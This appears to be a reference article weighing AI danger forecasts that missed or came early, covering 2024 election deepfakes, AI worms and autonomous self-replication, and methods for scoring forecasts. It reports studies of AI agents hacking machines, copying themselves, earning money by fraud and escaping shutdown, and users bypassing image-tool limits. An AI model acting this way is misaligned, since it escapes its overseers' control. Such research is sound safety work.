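# Predictions of dangerous AI capabilities that came too early or did not come true

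## What a prediction of AI danger claims, and how it can fail

Predictions of dangerous AI capabilities are forecasts that AI systems will become able to do serious harm, such as breaking into computers or deceiving voters on a large scale. Researchers, officials and journalists have made many of them since 2018, and some of the best known did not come true on time. Commentators expected deepfakes to wreck the 2024 elections. In 2023 some observers expected programs such as Auto-GPT to start copying themselves across the internet. Warnings of AI-driven computer worms have also recurred. These misses are hard to judge because researchers produced some of the feared capabilities in laboratories in 2025 and 2026. A warning that seemed wrong in 2024 may now look early, or it may have been right about the technology but wrong about what people would do with it.

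The cases share some vocabulary. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Its weights are the file of numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. An agent is an AI model set up to take actions with software tools over many steps. Auto-GPT was an agent wrapper, a program that calls a language model in a loop so that the model plans and acts toward a goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader word "scaffolding" for any extra software that helps a model do its tasks.

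A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next without a person's help. Unlike a virus, as IEEE explains, it doesn't have to attach itself to an existing program or file to travel. An AI worm uses a language model to spread, either by tricking AI assistants or by choosing its own attacks. Autonomous replication is the wider idea of an AI system getting a working copy of itself running on another computer without human help. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. "In the wild" means on real systems, outside a laboratory or test network.

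### Capability, use and harm

Suppose someone predicts in 2025 that AI worms will cripple hospitals by 2027. This prediction combines a capability claim (an AI system can spread from machine to machine), a use claim (somebody releases such a worm, or an AI system starts spreading unprompted) and a harm claim (hospitals stop working as a result). Each claim depends on the ones before it and can be false even if they are true.

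Risk analysts make much the same division. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models each risk by listing a hazard, an event and a consequence. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because harm also depends on how attackers behave and how vulnerable their targets are.

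A dangerous capability can be much more likely to exist than to cause serious harm. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the capability will exist by a certain date, gives a 30% chance that somebody will then use it, and gives a 10% chance that such use will do serious harm. The chance of serious harm by this route is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 2.7%. The forecaster can consistently sound alarmed about the technology and fairly relaxed about hospitals. If a journalist reports only the 90%, readers may mistake it for the chance of disaster.

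A prediction about what AI can do may come true even when a prediction about how it will be used does not. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports an experiment from June 2026 in which researchers released an AI worm from one attacking machine into an isolated virtual network. To spread, the worm had to find a weakness in the next computer, gain administrator privileges there, and install and start an independent copy of itself. Individual attacks were fragile, but the copies kept returning to difficult targets until an attack worked. Anyone who had predicted a working AI worm by mid-2026 was right, but a prediction that this worm would be loose on the internet would have been right only about the capability, because the researchers kept it in a closed network.

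Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* gave practical reasons for such a gap. Large models run to hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. This objection is much weaker for small models.

Predictions about election deepfakes failed at a later step. Forecasters were right about capability and use, since people did make and circulate deepfakes of politicians in 2024, but the deepfakes did not wreck elections as predicted.

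A claim that a system can do something also depends on the conditions. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". If a worm spreads through a test network, that shows it can spread through that network. The claim that it could get through a company's defences with staff watching is a further capability claim, and a forecaster who has only the test result should say which of the two they mean.

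The evidence for the three claims also differs in quality. Capability is the easiest to check because researchers can test for it. But benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, mostly show whether a capability exists; Jackson and colleagues point out that they do not measure how likely or how consequential its use would be. The natural source of evidence for use is incident reports, but public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. A lack of reported AI-driven attacks is therefore some evidence that none have happened, but weaker evidence than it would be if the people filling in the reports routinely looked for AI. Estimates of harm vary considerably between sources.

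### Five ways a prediction can turn out

Once it is clear which claim a forecaster made, the next step is to compare it with events. Five outcomes cover the cases.

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Right by its date | The event happened on or before the deadline. |
| Right but later than predicted | The event happened after the deadline. |
| Failed | The deadline has passed and the event has not happened. |
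| Unresolved | The deadline has not passed and the event has not happened. |
| Too vague to score | Nobody can say what event, or what date, would settle the matter. |

A verdict of "failed" is sometimes provisional. If an AI worm eventually spreads in the wild, a prediction that one would do so by the end of 2024 will change from "failed" to "right but later than predicted". A failed prediction about the 2024 elections cannot be reclassified this way, because those elections are over. Both are overestimates, which here means predictions that a danger would arrive sooner, or do more harm, than it did.

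The same sorting applies to reassurances. "No AI worm will spread before 2030" is a prediction with a deadline, and it fails if one spreads in 2027. That error is an underestimate, meaning that the danger came sooner or did more harm than predicted.

Counting predictions before all their deadlines have passed can bias the tally. One prediction that is still unresolved comes from the AI company Anthropic. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) tested whether models could copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. One small model, with nine billion parameters (the numbers in its weights), got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the separate steps of replication, but made mistakes when they had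 to do them in sequence. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, could do the whole sequence in a simplified test.

Zhou and Freeman then made a dated prediction: if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match that level by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, the prediction is unresolved, with less than a month left. It covers only capability in a simplified test, not whether anyone will release such a program or what damage it would do. If progress in small models slows and they miss the date, the error will lie in the assumption about the trend, which matters when deciding whether to count the forecast as failed.

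### The trouble with "could"

The same article opens by suggesting that small models "may be months away" from being able to replicate on such devices. This is a reasonable way to introduce a finding, but it is very hard to score as a prediction. Even if small models still cannot do this in 2028, it will remain true that they *might* have been months away in October 2026.

Most public warnings about AI are claims that something could happen. If it doesn't happen, that doesn't show it was impossible, but a single laboratory demonstration is enough to prove a claim about what AI could do. Evidence can therefore confirm these warnings but not refute them, and a person who issues many of them will build up a list of successes without having shown any skill at judging when something will happen or how likely it is.

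Words that sound more definite can still be vague. When participants in one forecasting workshop were asked what probability they would attach to "a fair chance", their answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Yet scholars, practitioners and pundits often prefer to leave their uncertainty vague when they debate foreign policy, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), who used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to study what numerical precision adds.

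There is a case for warning only that something "could" happen. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a doctor whose patient insists on trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would kill, only warned that nobody knew which dose would be dangerous. The essay argues that "maybe it will happen now" does not become a failed prediction each time it doesn't happen.

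That seems right as far as it goes, but a crank could use the doctor's defence equally well. A warner who loses no credit when the danger stays away deserves little when it arrives. The essay's remedy is to ask how high a chance the warner gave, which requires the warning to include a number. Someone who said 2% should lose trust slowly as the years pass without incident, and someone who said 98% should lose it fast.

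### Scoring a probability

The usual way to score a stated probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single yes-or-no event, the score is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible.

A forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not happen and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it does. The forecaster has to state the number, because readers can interpret a phrase like the workshop's "fair chance" differently. If the event does not happen, a reader who took the phrase to mean 15% would score the forecast at 0.02, and one who took it to mean 75% would score it at 0.56.

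The score squares the error so that forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of the event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* will on average score (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecast doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 30% and a forecaster who knows this says 90% to get attention, the average score worsens from 0.21 to 0.57.

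The method has two weaknesses when applied to AI danger. First, a single score is little evidence of skill, because an event given a 30% chance should fail to happen seven times in ten, and it takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck. Second, the score barely changes between one small probability and another. If a catastrophe does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001. They are practically tied on a leaderboard, but a tenfold difference in the chance of a catastrophe is very large for anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

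### What a missed deadline shows

Scores measure forecasters' accuracy over many events. Often, though, a forecaster has warned of a single event that has not happened, and readers must decide how much to keep trusting that forecaster. Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 30% chance of happening each year, forecaster B gives it a 3% chance, and three years pass without it.

If A is right about the yearly chance, the probability of three quiet years is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. If B is right, it is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.913. Bayes' rule says to weigh each forecaster by how well their view predicted what happened. For someone who began with equal trust in both, the share of trust that A now deserves is

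0.343 / (0.343 + 0.913) = 0.27,

or about 27%. A has lost ground but is still in the running. Someone who began with 80% trust in A, perhaps because of A's record on other questions, should still have about 60%.

Years without the event lower the forecast less than people tend to expect. With equal trust in A and B, the chance of the event in the first year was 16.5%, halfway between 30% and 3%. After three years without it, the chance for the fourth is about 10%. Trust in A falls to about 4% only after ten such years. If the event happens in the fourth year, trust in A jumps from 27% to 79%, so it would have been much too early to dismiss A after the third year.

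A miss is even weaker evidence when the predicted probability is lower. The Astral Codex Ten essay gives a similar example, in which one theory implies a 2% chance of disaster at each step and its rival implies none. If the two theories start out equally likely, three steps without disaster lower the probability of the first only from 50% to 48.5%.

Forecasters use the same set-up for AI. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across nearly all mental tasks, might arrive. The research institute Epoch AI explains that the framework treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every year of failure lowers the estimate of that chance. The forecaster must decide at the start how quickly the estimate should fall.

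A constant yearly chance is the weakest assumption here. AI systems improve, and the Astral Codex Ten essay argues that we should expect the danger from them to rise with time, as the danger from a drug rises with the dose. Suppose A had said 3% for the first year, 10% for the second and 30% for the third, instead of 30% every year. Three quiet years would then leave A with about 40% of the trust, not 27%, because most of the risk that A described lay at the end of the period or beyond it. A forecaster can abuse this by postponing the dangerous year each time it arrives. Putting the whole schedule in writing before the first year begins guards against this.

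The sum also doesn't show which part of a warning was wrong. If A's 30% was the chance of serious harm, three years without such harm could mean that A overrated the technology, or that A was right about the technology but misjudged how many people would want to use it or how well their targets would cope.

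## Four explanations of the warnings that did not come true

People who have looked back at these warnings disagree about why they did not come true. Some think the warners misunderstood how harm comes about, while others think they got only the date wrong. Governments and companies may also have prevented the harm by reacting to the warnings in time. Some people think warning too late is the more serious mistake, because dangerous capabilities have often arrived sooner than forecasters expected, and they accept a few false alarms to avoid missing a real danger.

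### Making the fakes was never the hard part

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubted the election warnings before the 2024 elections. When Meta released its open-weight language model LLaMA in 2023, they argued that it would not lead to a wave of misinformation. They repeated their reasons in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Before a fake can change an election, somebody has to make it, get it in front of voters and convince them. AI makes fakes much cheaper to produce but does little to help distribute them, and Kapoor and Narayanan consider distribution the bottleneck.

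To check the point about cost, they estimated what each deceptive fake in a database of AI use in the 2024 elections would have cost to make without AI. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. In the best-known American case, voters in New Hampshire got a phone call from a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asking them not to vote in the primary. The call was a fixed recording, so a voice impersonator could have made it about as easily. Propagandists also had cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI. For example, somebody slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words.

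The other half of the argument is about demand. People look for information that fits what they already believe, so misinformation does best among those who agree with it, and they don't need a polished fake to pass it on. People on the other side are very hard to convince, even with a good fake. Extra misinformation therefore competes for the attention of the same few partisans. Kapoor and Narayanan add that this may apply best to close races in polarised countries, where the parties are about equally good at reaching voters.

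*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from research on how people use media. A larger supply of misinformation would spread further only if people wanted more of it than they could find. Misinformation is already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user consumes very little. The paper compares misinformation to conspiracy theories, which are easy to find across the world but more popular in more corrupt countries.

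They also considered whether AI would make misinformation more convincing. It might, but it can improve reliable news too, and people read far more of that. If 98 of every 100 items a person reads are reliable and AI makes reliable items 1% more appealing, that person will read about one more of them. Misleading items, the other two, would have to become 49% more appealing to gain as much. Simon and colleagues estimate that, to match the gain in reliable news, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading items 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable ones, and they know of no argument that it would. Their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and they do not rule out worse effects elsewhere.

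Research on political advertising supports the same conclusion. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, note that more than $15 billion went into the 2024 American election cycle, although studies keep finding that campaigns change few minds. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. If professionals with that much money persuade so few voters, someone with a deepfake will probably do no better. A small effect could still decide a very close race, so this evidence is stronger against predictions of widespread disruption than against the possibility that a deepfake could change the result of such a race.

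Simon and Altay also ask why so many people expected worse. They mention the belief that technology drives events by itself, the rewards for attracting attention, and self-serving claims from industry and academia. There is also a well-documented tendency to think that other people are easier to fool than oneself. These reasons may explain why the warnings were so popular, but people can warn for selfish reasons and still be right, so whether the warnings were wrong depends on the evidence about voters.

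None of this applies directly to computer worms or self-copying agents, because computers have no political views and worms spread themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor make a wider version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which distinguishes capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI will probably become more and more capable, but they deny that it must also become more powerful, because people can keep control of what AI systems are able to reach.

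Their example is phishing, the use of emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A model can't reliably tell a persuasive marketing email from a phishing one, so they expect little from training it to refuse. But email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

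They treat an AI agent that escapes and copies itself as a case of misalignment, meaning that a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. One reason they give is that organisations trust a system with important work only after it has behaved well in less important work, so a dangerous system would fail at an earlier stage. That is a fair point about systems that organisations adopt, but somebody can release a worm without waiting for anyone to adopt it. For worms, their case therefore depends almost entirely on the filters, patches and other defences.

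By late 2026 this camp expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they want risk management to centre on society's ability to withstand shocks. Widespread harm that got past ordinary defences would therefore count against their view, but a laboratory demonstration of a feared capability would not.

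### Right about the danger, wrong about the date

The case for "early, not wrong" is much stronger for self-copying agents than for elections. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, then at the French Centre for AI Safety, made the case for agents in May 2024 in *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*. He thought that programs such as Auto-GPT already showed what autonomous AI might look like. To copy itself, an agent would have to open an account with a cloud company, pay for a virtual machine, install its weights there and start the copy. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had completed a few of the tasks that testers associated with self-copying, though not reliably, and without special training to act as an agent. Segerie saw no reason to expect the remaining obstacles to last.

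He also gave a reason why the change could be sudden. Say each copy needs one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs these models, and renting one costs $1 an hour. If each copy earns $1.10 an hour, 100 copies can pay for 110 in the next hour, and their number doubles about every seven hours. If each earns only 90 cents, 100 copies can pay for only 90, and soon none are left. (The $1 is Segerie's figure, and the earnings are made up for illustration.) An agent just short of breaking even would therefore look harmless, but a slightly better one could start to spread. Segerie expected the growth to level off eventually.

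With a threshold like this, little will happen in the years before it is reached, whether or not the danger is real. People who think the warnings were early can reasonably say that 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence about 2027, but they have to say where the threshold is. When Segerie was asked how long we had, the answer was that it might be six months or five years, and the five years don't end until 2029.

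Researchers who tested models made a more careful version of the claim. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, an early study of replication, found in 2023 that agents could complete only the easiest tasks, but it did not rule out that the next generation of models would succeed. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues concluded from the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. In May 2026, the AI safety group Palisade Research got models to hack into deliberately vulnerable machines and copy themselves there. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reported the researchers' conclusion that autonomous self-replication was "no longer hypothetical".

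Agents could also spread without copying any weights, which would require less of the model. *Personality self-replicators*, published in March 2026 by a writer who uses the name eggsyntax, describes how this could work. The files that make an agent on the OpenClaw framework distinctive come to about 50 kilobytes of text. The agent can put them on another server, install the free framework and keep using a model that a company runs elsewhere. On this account, the first self-copying agents could arrive before models can steal their own weights. The harm eggsyntax expects is also smaller, closer to that of computer viruses than to the end of human control.

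Much of the disagreement is about what happens after an agent has copied itself. A commenter on Segerie's essay objected that such agents would live at the fringes of society, dodging people who wanted to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories despite having far less computing power, and once they handled large sums of money they would also have to fool the police. The commenter added that researchers had introduced replication mainly as a benchmark, because it is easy to measure and roughly tracks other dangers, and that people later mistook it for a prediction of how a disaster would happen.

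METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in a November 2024 analysis. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale, since they might earn money through email fraud and obtain computing power without legal standing. This dispute is about policing and markets, so an AI successfully copying itself in a test network does not settle it.

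The argument from timing is much weaker for elections. In *Why didn't AI 'happen' in 2024's elections?*, Who Targets Me, a group that follows political campaigning, did give as one reason that AI tools "aren't very good yet". Most of its other reasons would still apply if the tools improved: campaigns fear for their reputations, journalists expose fakes, and most people are hard to persuade. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea that effective AI disinformation is only a matter of time. They point out that similar fears followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and of the far more powerful LLaMA in 2023, and that neither model led to known persuasion of voters on a large scale. If weak tools had been the obstacle, better ones should have made at least some difference by then. Anyone who thinks election deepfakes are merely late would have to explain what threshold the earlier tools failed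 to cross.

### Warnings that may have worked

One explanation is that the warnings helped prevent the harm they predicted. On this view, companies, platforms and governments took precautions because people had warned them, and the harm would have come otherwise. Its absence therefore doesn't show that the warnings were foolish. It is easier to find people who make parts of this argument than anyone who defends all of it.

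Parts of this explanation are well supported. OpenAI held back the weights of its most capable GPT-2 models in 2019, largely because it feared that people would use them for misinformation. Late in the 2024 American campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the election. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone networks, fined the man behind the fake Biden call $6 million. Who Targets Me gives AI and social media companies some credit for trying to stop abuse, but says they often fail. Simon and colleagues attribute the rarity of misinformation in rich democracies to the work of journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals.

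But a warning deserves credit only if it led to a precaution that would not otherwise have existed, and if that precaution stopped harm that was really on its way. Journalists were checking facts long before deepfakes existed, and the rules against such phone calls were also years old. If old institutions provided most of the defence, the people who gave the warnings underrated them, as Kapoor and Narayanan say.

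The restrictions on AI tools are the best candidates, since companies plainly adopted some of them in response to public worry. But people could get around them. The Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* notes that clever users bypassed limits on pictures of political figures, and that anyone could run an open-weight model with its safety features removed. People who wanted a deepfake in 2024 could generally get one. Precautions might still have reduced the number of deepfakes or slowed the spread of the worst ones.

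If the models behind agents in 2023 were too weak to set up working copies of themselves, there was nothing for precautions to prevent. The explanation that precautions worked becomes more plausible as models improve. By March 2026, as eggsyntax noted, some commercial laboratories had begun to introduce safeguards against the theft of weights by their own models. If no model copied itself in 2027, the reason would therefore be harder to identify than it was for 2023.

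### The opposite mistake

A person who worries about AI could accept that every famous false alarm was simply wrong and still think that forecasters as a group are too relaxed. Famous false alarms are easy to remember, but the capabilities that arrived earlier than forecasters expected may outnumber them.

Research on self-replication provides some support. In March 2025, researchers reported that AI systems had copied themselves without human help (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). They noted that earlier evaluations had found AI systems lacking the planning, creativity and persistence needed for even some replication-related tasks. The researchers had given systems the whole job of copying themselves, while earlier testers had mostly set separate parts of it, so some of the difference in results may come from what each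 group counted as replication. Even so, anyone relying on the earlier tests would have thought the capability was further away than these researchers found it to be.

Errors in this direction are to be expected, because a failed test shows only that the model failed with the tools, instructions and effort that those testers used. Someone else may get better results from the same model. The 2023 replication study warned that further training of existing models could produce much more competent agents, even if the training did not aim at replication. It is easy to mistake a model's performance on a failed test for the most it can do, when it is only a minimum. This reasoning does not apply to harm, because the obstacles to harm include voters, police and network administrators as well as the model's limits.

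The rest of the argument is about the danger of waiting. Segerie thinks that agents which can copy themselves, adapt and avoid shutdown would be past the point of no return, and he puts the chance of a gradual loss of control from there at 60%. If he is right, one missed danger could do more harm than many false alarms. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* makes a similar argument about policy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had proposed starting with laws that require transparency, so that governments could gather evidence before they imposed stricter rules. Transformer replied that Amodei also expected "powerful AI" within one or two years, which leaves governments very little time to gather that evidence.

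Narayanan and Kapoor object to the arithmetic behind such comparisons. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. For AI catastrophe, there is no record of similar events and no precise model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. The downsides of acting are just as uncertain. Keeping powerful AI in few hands, for instance, might prevent a disaster or leave defenders without the tools they need. This objection is strong against a policy that depends on one exact probability, but weaker against precautions with little downside, which can be worth taking across a wide range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour measures that help whatever AI turns out to be like.

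False alarms also do damage. Simon and colleagues worry that exaggerated warnings about misinformation reduce people's trust in accurate news and draw attention away from harms such as pornographic deepfakes of women.

### Which explanations can be true together

The explanations conflict much less if no single one has to cover every case. Kapoor and Narayanan can be right that voters are hard to sway, and Segerie can be right that self-copying agents were a few years off, because the first claim is about people and the second is about whether a program can pay for the servers it runs on.

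The explanations conflict when people apply them to the same harm at the same time. If better deepfakes would not have changed the 2024 elections, the warnings about those elections were not just too early, and the platforms' new rules did not protect the elections. If Auto-GPT was incapable of spreading in 2023, precautions cannot explain why it did not spread. Over a longer period, both explanations can apply, with weak models preventing the harm at first and precautions preventing it as the models improve.

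The claim that underestimates are more common is about the whole record, so it is compatible with any explanation of a particular miss. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept it for capabilities, which they expect to improve fast, and still say that forecasters overestimate harm. They would not accept the further conclusion that false alarms are worth tolerating.

People who disagree about these warnings can still want some of the same policies. A summary of Kapoor (2025) in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* lists several policies that the sceptics share with the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both groups think that developers should have to be transparent, that independent auditors should check them, and that AI should not control critical systems by itself.

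### The questions that divide them

Five questions separate the explanations, and the evidence for each is different.

- Was only the date wrong? For agents, the test is whether stronger models start to spread outside laboratories. For elections, Narayanan and Kapoor have made a prediction that could fail: AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If it is, the view that election deepfakes were merely early will look much better.

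- Does a capability shown in a laboratory lead to harm? Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, thinks the gap is closing. Landymore, in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, quotes him as saying that we are nearing a point at which nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Outside experts who spoke to Live Science about the same experiment were more concerned that criminals would use agents to automate familiar hacking techniques. In that case harm could come from the capability without any AI system running wild.

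- Did precautions matter? It would help to compare places that took them with places that did not. The search company Perplexity, for example, kept answering election questions when Google and OpenAI stopped. If the harm was no worse where people took fewer precautions, the precautions probably deserve little credit.

- Which error was more common? The answer may depend on whether one counts capabilities or harms. It also depends on including predictions that nobody remembers, since a forecast that was slightly too relaxed rarely makes the news.

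- Which error costs more? A false alarm about elections may cost some trust and some badly aimed laws, and people can repair much of that. Segerie's argument depends on a loss that nobody could repair. Someone who doubts that such a loss is possible will tolerate far fewer false alarms than he does, even if they agree about every past forecast.

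## Election deepfakes in 2024 and 2026

Elections are a good test of warnings about AI because they happen on a known date and produce an official count. More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people had predicted that cheap, convincing fakes would do serious damage.

### What people predicted

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a report on global risks, based on a survey of nearly 1,500 experts. They ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk over the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war between states. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, quote the Forum's warning that AI was "amplifying manipulated and distorted information that could destabilize societies". The ranking was less of a forecast than it sounded, because it covered all false information, whether or not AI produced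 it, and the experts rated the severity of the problem without estimating the chance that it would disrupt any election.

Some individuals were blunter. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press in late 2023 that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", though he added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he was worried about the coming election, particularly about models that could manipulate people in one-to-one conversation, which he called "a significant area of concern". Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, went furthest, saying in a March 2023 talk that 2024 would be "the last human election". They meant that people would still stand for office after 2024, but the side with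 more computing power would win.

According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, 2024 was the first American presidential election since the public had gained easy access to tools that generate images, audio and video. Journalists called it the first "AI election". The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) reports that experts had warned AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud.

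None of these people gave a probability or said what would prove them wrong. Altman's concern is too vague to score. Etzioni's "tsunami" is also vague, but it implies that AI fakes would make up a large part of the false material voters saw, and researchers can check that. Harris and Raskin's claim is about the elections after 2024, so the 2026 American midterms were an early test of it and the 2028 presidential election will be a better one.

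People had voiced similar fears before earlier elections. In 2018, IEEE Spectrum reported a bet among AI researchers on whether, by the end of that year, a deepfake video of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it. The doubters won. The bet was a much better test than most predictions about 2024 because it set a number and a deadline, although such a video would have shown only that a fake could spread, not that it could change votes. The same fears before the 2020 American election did not come true either. The best-known doctored political video of that period was a cheap fake, made by slowing down footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, so that she sounded drunk. Worry about doctored images is older than computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions an American bill of 1912, which died in the Senate, that would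 have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent.

### Counting the fakes of 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in the magazine WIRED's database of known uses of AI in elections around the world. In 39 of them, nobody had meant to deceive. These included parodies, wrong answers that chatbots gave to honest questions, and campaigns that used AI openly. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, used a clone of his own voice to read out typed messages when he met voters. Journalists in Venezuela presented critical news through AI avatars to avoid retribution from the government. Another four cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. The remaining 35 were deceptive political items from a year of elections.

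The sorting depends on the two researchers' judgement of other people's intentions, and they had predicted before the elections that AI misinformation would matter little. But they published a correction after their first version overstated the result by saying that *most* of the uses were not deceptive. They also found an error that overstated the use of AI: WIRED's database included a video made with a hired stage actor and no AI.

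AI can influence voters without fooling them, so leaving out the undeceptive half misses some of its possible effects. In Indonesia, the Golkar party made a video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. His son-in-law Prabowo Subianto, whom Golkar also supported, soon won the presidency (NPR, 2024). Prabowo is a former general accused of human rights abuses, and cartoon avatars made with AI helped him look likeable. Few Indonesians probably believed the Suharto video was real, but it may still have swayed some of them. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the avatars as ordinary propaganda that would have cost very little to make without AI.

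Other counts compared AI fakes with the rest of the false material. The News Literacy Project, an American education nonprofit, collected about 1,000 false items on the 2024 election and found that about 6% involved AI. Cheap fakes were seven times as common in its collection as AI-generated content. One fact-checking group in India reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

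Fact-checkers surely missed some deepfakes, and a good fake is easier to miss than a crude one. If they caught 90% of cheap fakes but only 50% of deepfakes, the true American ratio would be about four cheap fakes to each deepfake (7 × 0.5 / 0.9) instead of seven. The two would have been equally common only if fact-checkers were seven times as likely to catch a cheap fake as a deepfake.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, counted only items that had gone viral. It found 27, of which 16 concerned the British general election and 11 the French and European Union elections. According to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?*, the institute saw almost no evidence that AI had affected the results. Counting viral items makes sense, since a fake that nobody sees can't change a vote, but it leaves out what people share privately. A trader in Jaipur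 told NPR that friends had been forwarding him AI-generated memes. None of these methods would detect a chatbot persuading one person at a time, which Altman had worried about.

People who keep databases of election deepfakes acknowledge that they are incomplete. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that its own collection and three others each held fewer than 100 examples a few months before the presidential election. A Purdue University team, which also included posts by ordinary users, had just under 500 going back to 2017, and Brookings considered even that far from representative. Some campaigns also hid their use of AI. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) drew on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven American campaigns, and three of the companies said that campaigns would buy their products only if the public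 never found out. The same interviews suggest there was little to hide, since only a handful of candidates were using AI at all.

All these counts measure the number of fakes, which is weak evidence of their effect on votes. One convincing recording released the night before a close election would do more harm than a thousand fakes that nobody believes.

### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

A similar recording spread online in Slovakia two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Both of them said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. Slovakia restricts campaigning just before a vote, which made the recording harder to answer. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer, and some commentators abroad described the election as the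 first that a deepfake had swung.

There is little evidence that the recording decided the election. Smer won by about five percentage points. To account for that margin, the recording would have had to move one voter in 40 from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or one in 20 from Progressive Slovakia to a third party. Smer had also led many polls before the recording appeared. The result was a surprise partly because exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, but the recording can't explain why the exit polls differed from the result. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so their polls should have reflected any votes the recording changed. A smaller effect is quite possible, but it couldn't be detected from the result.

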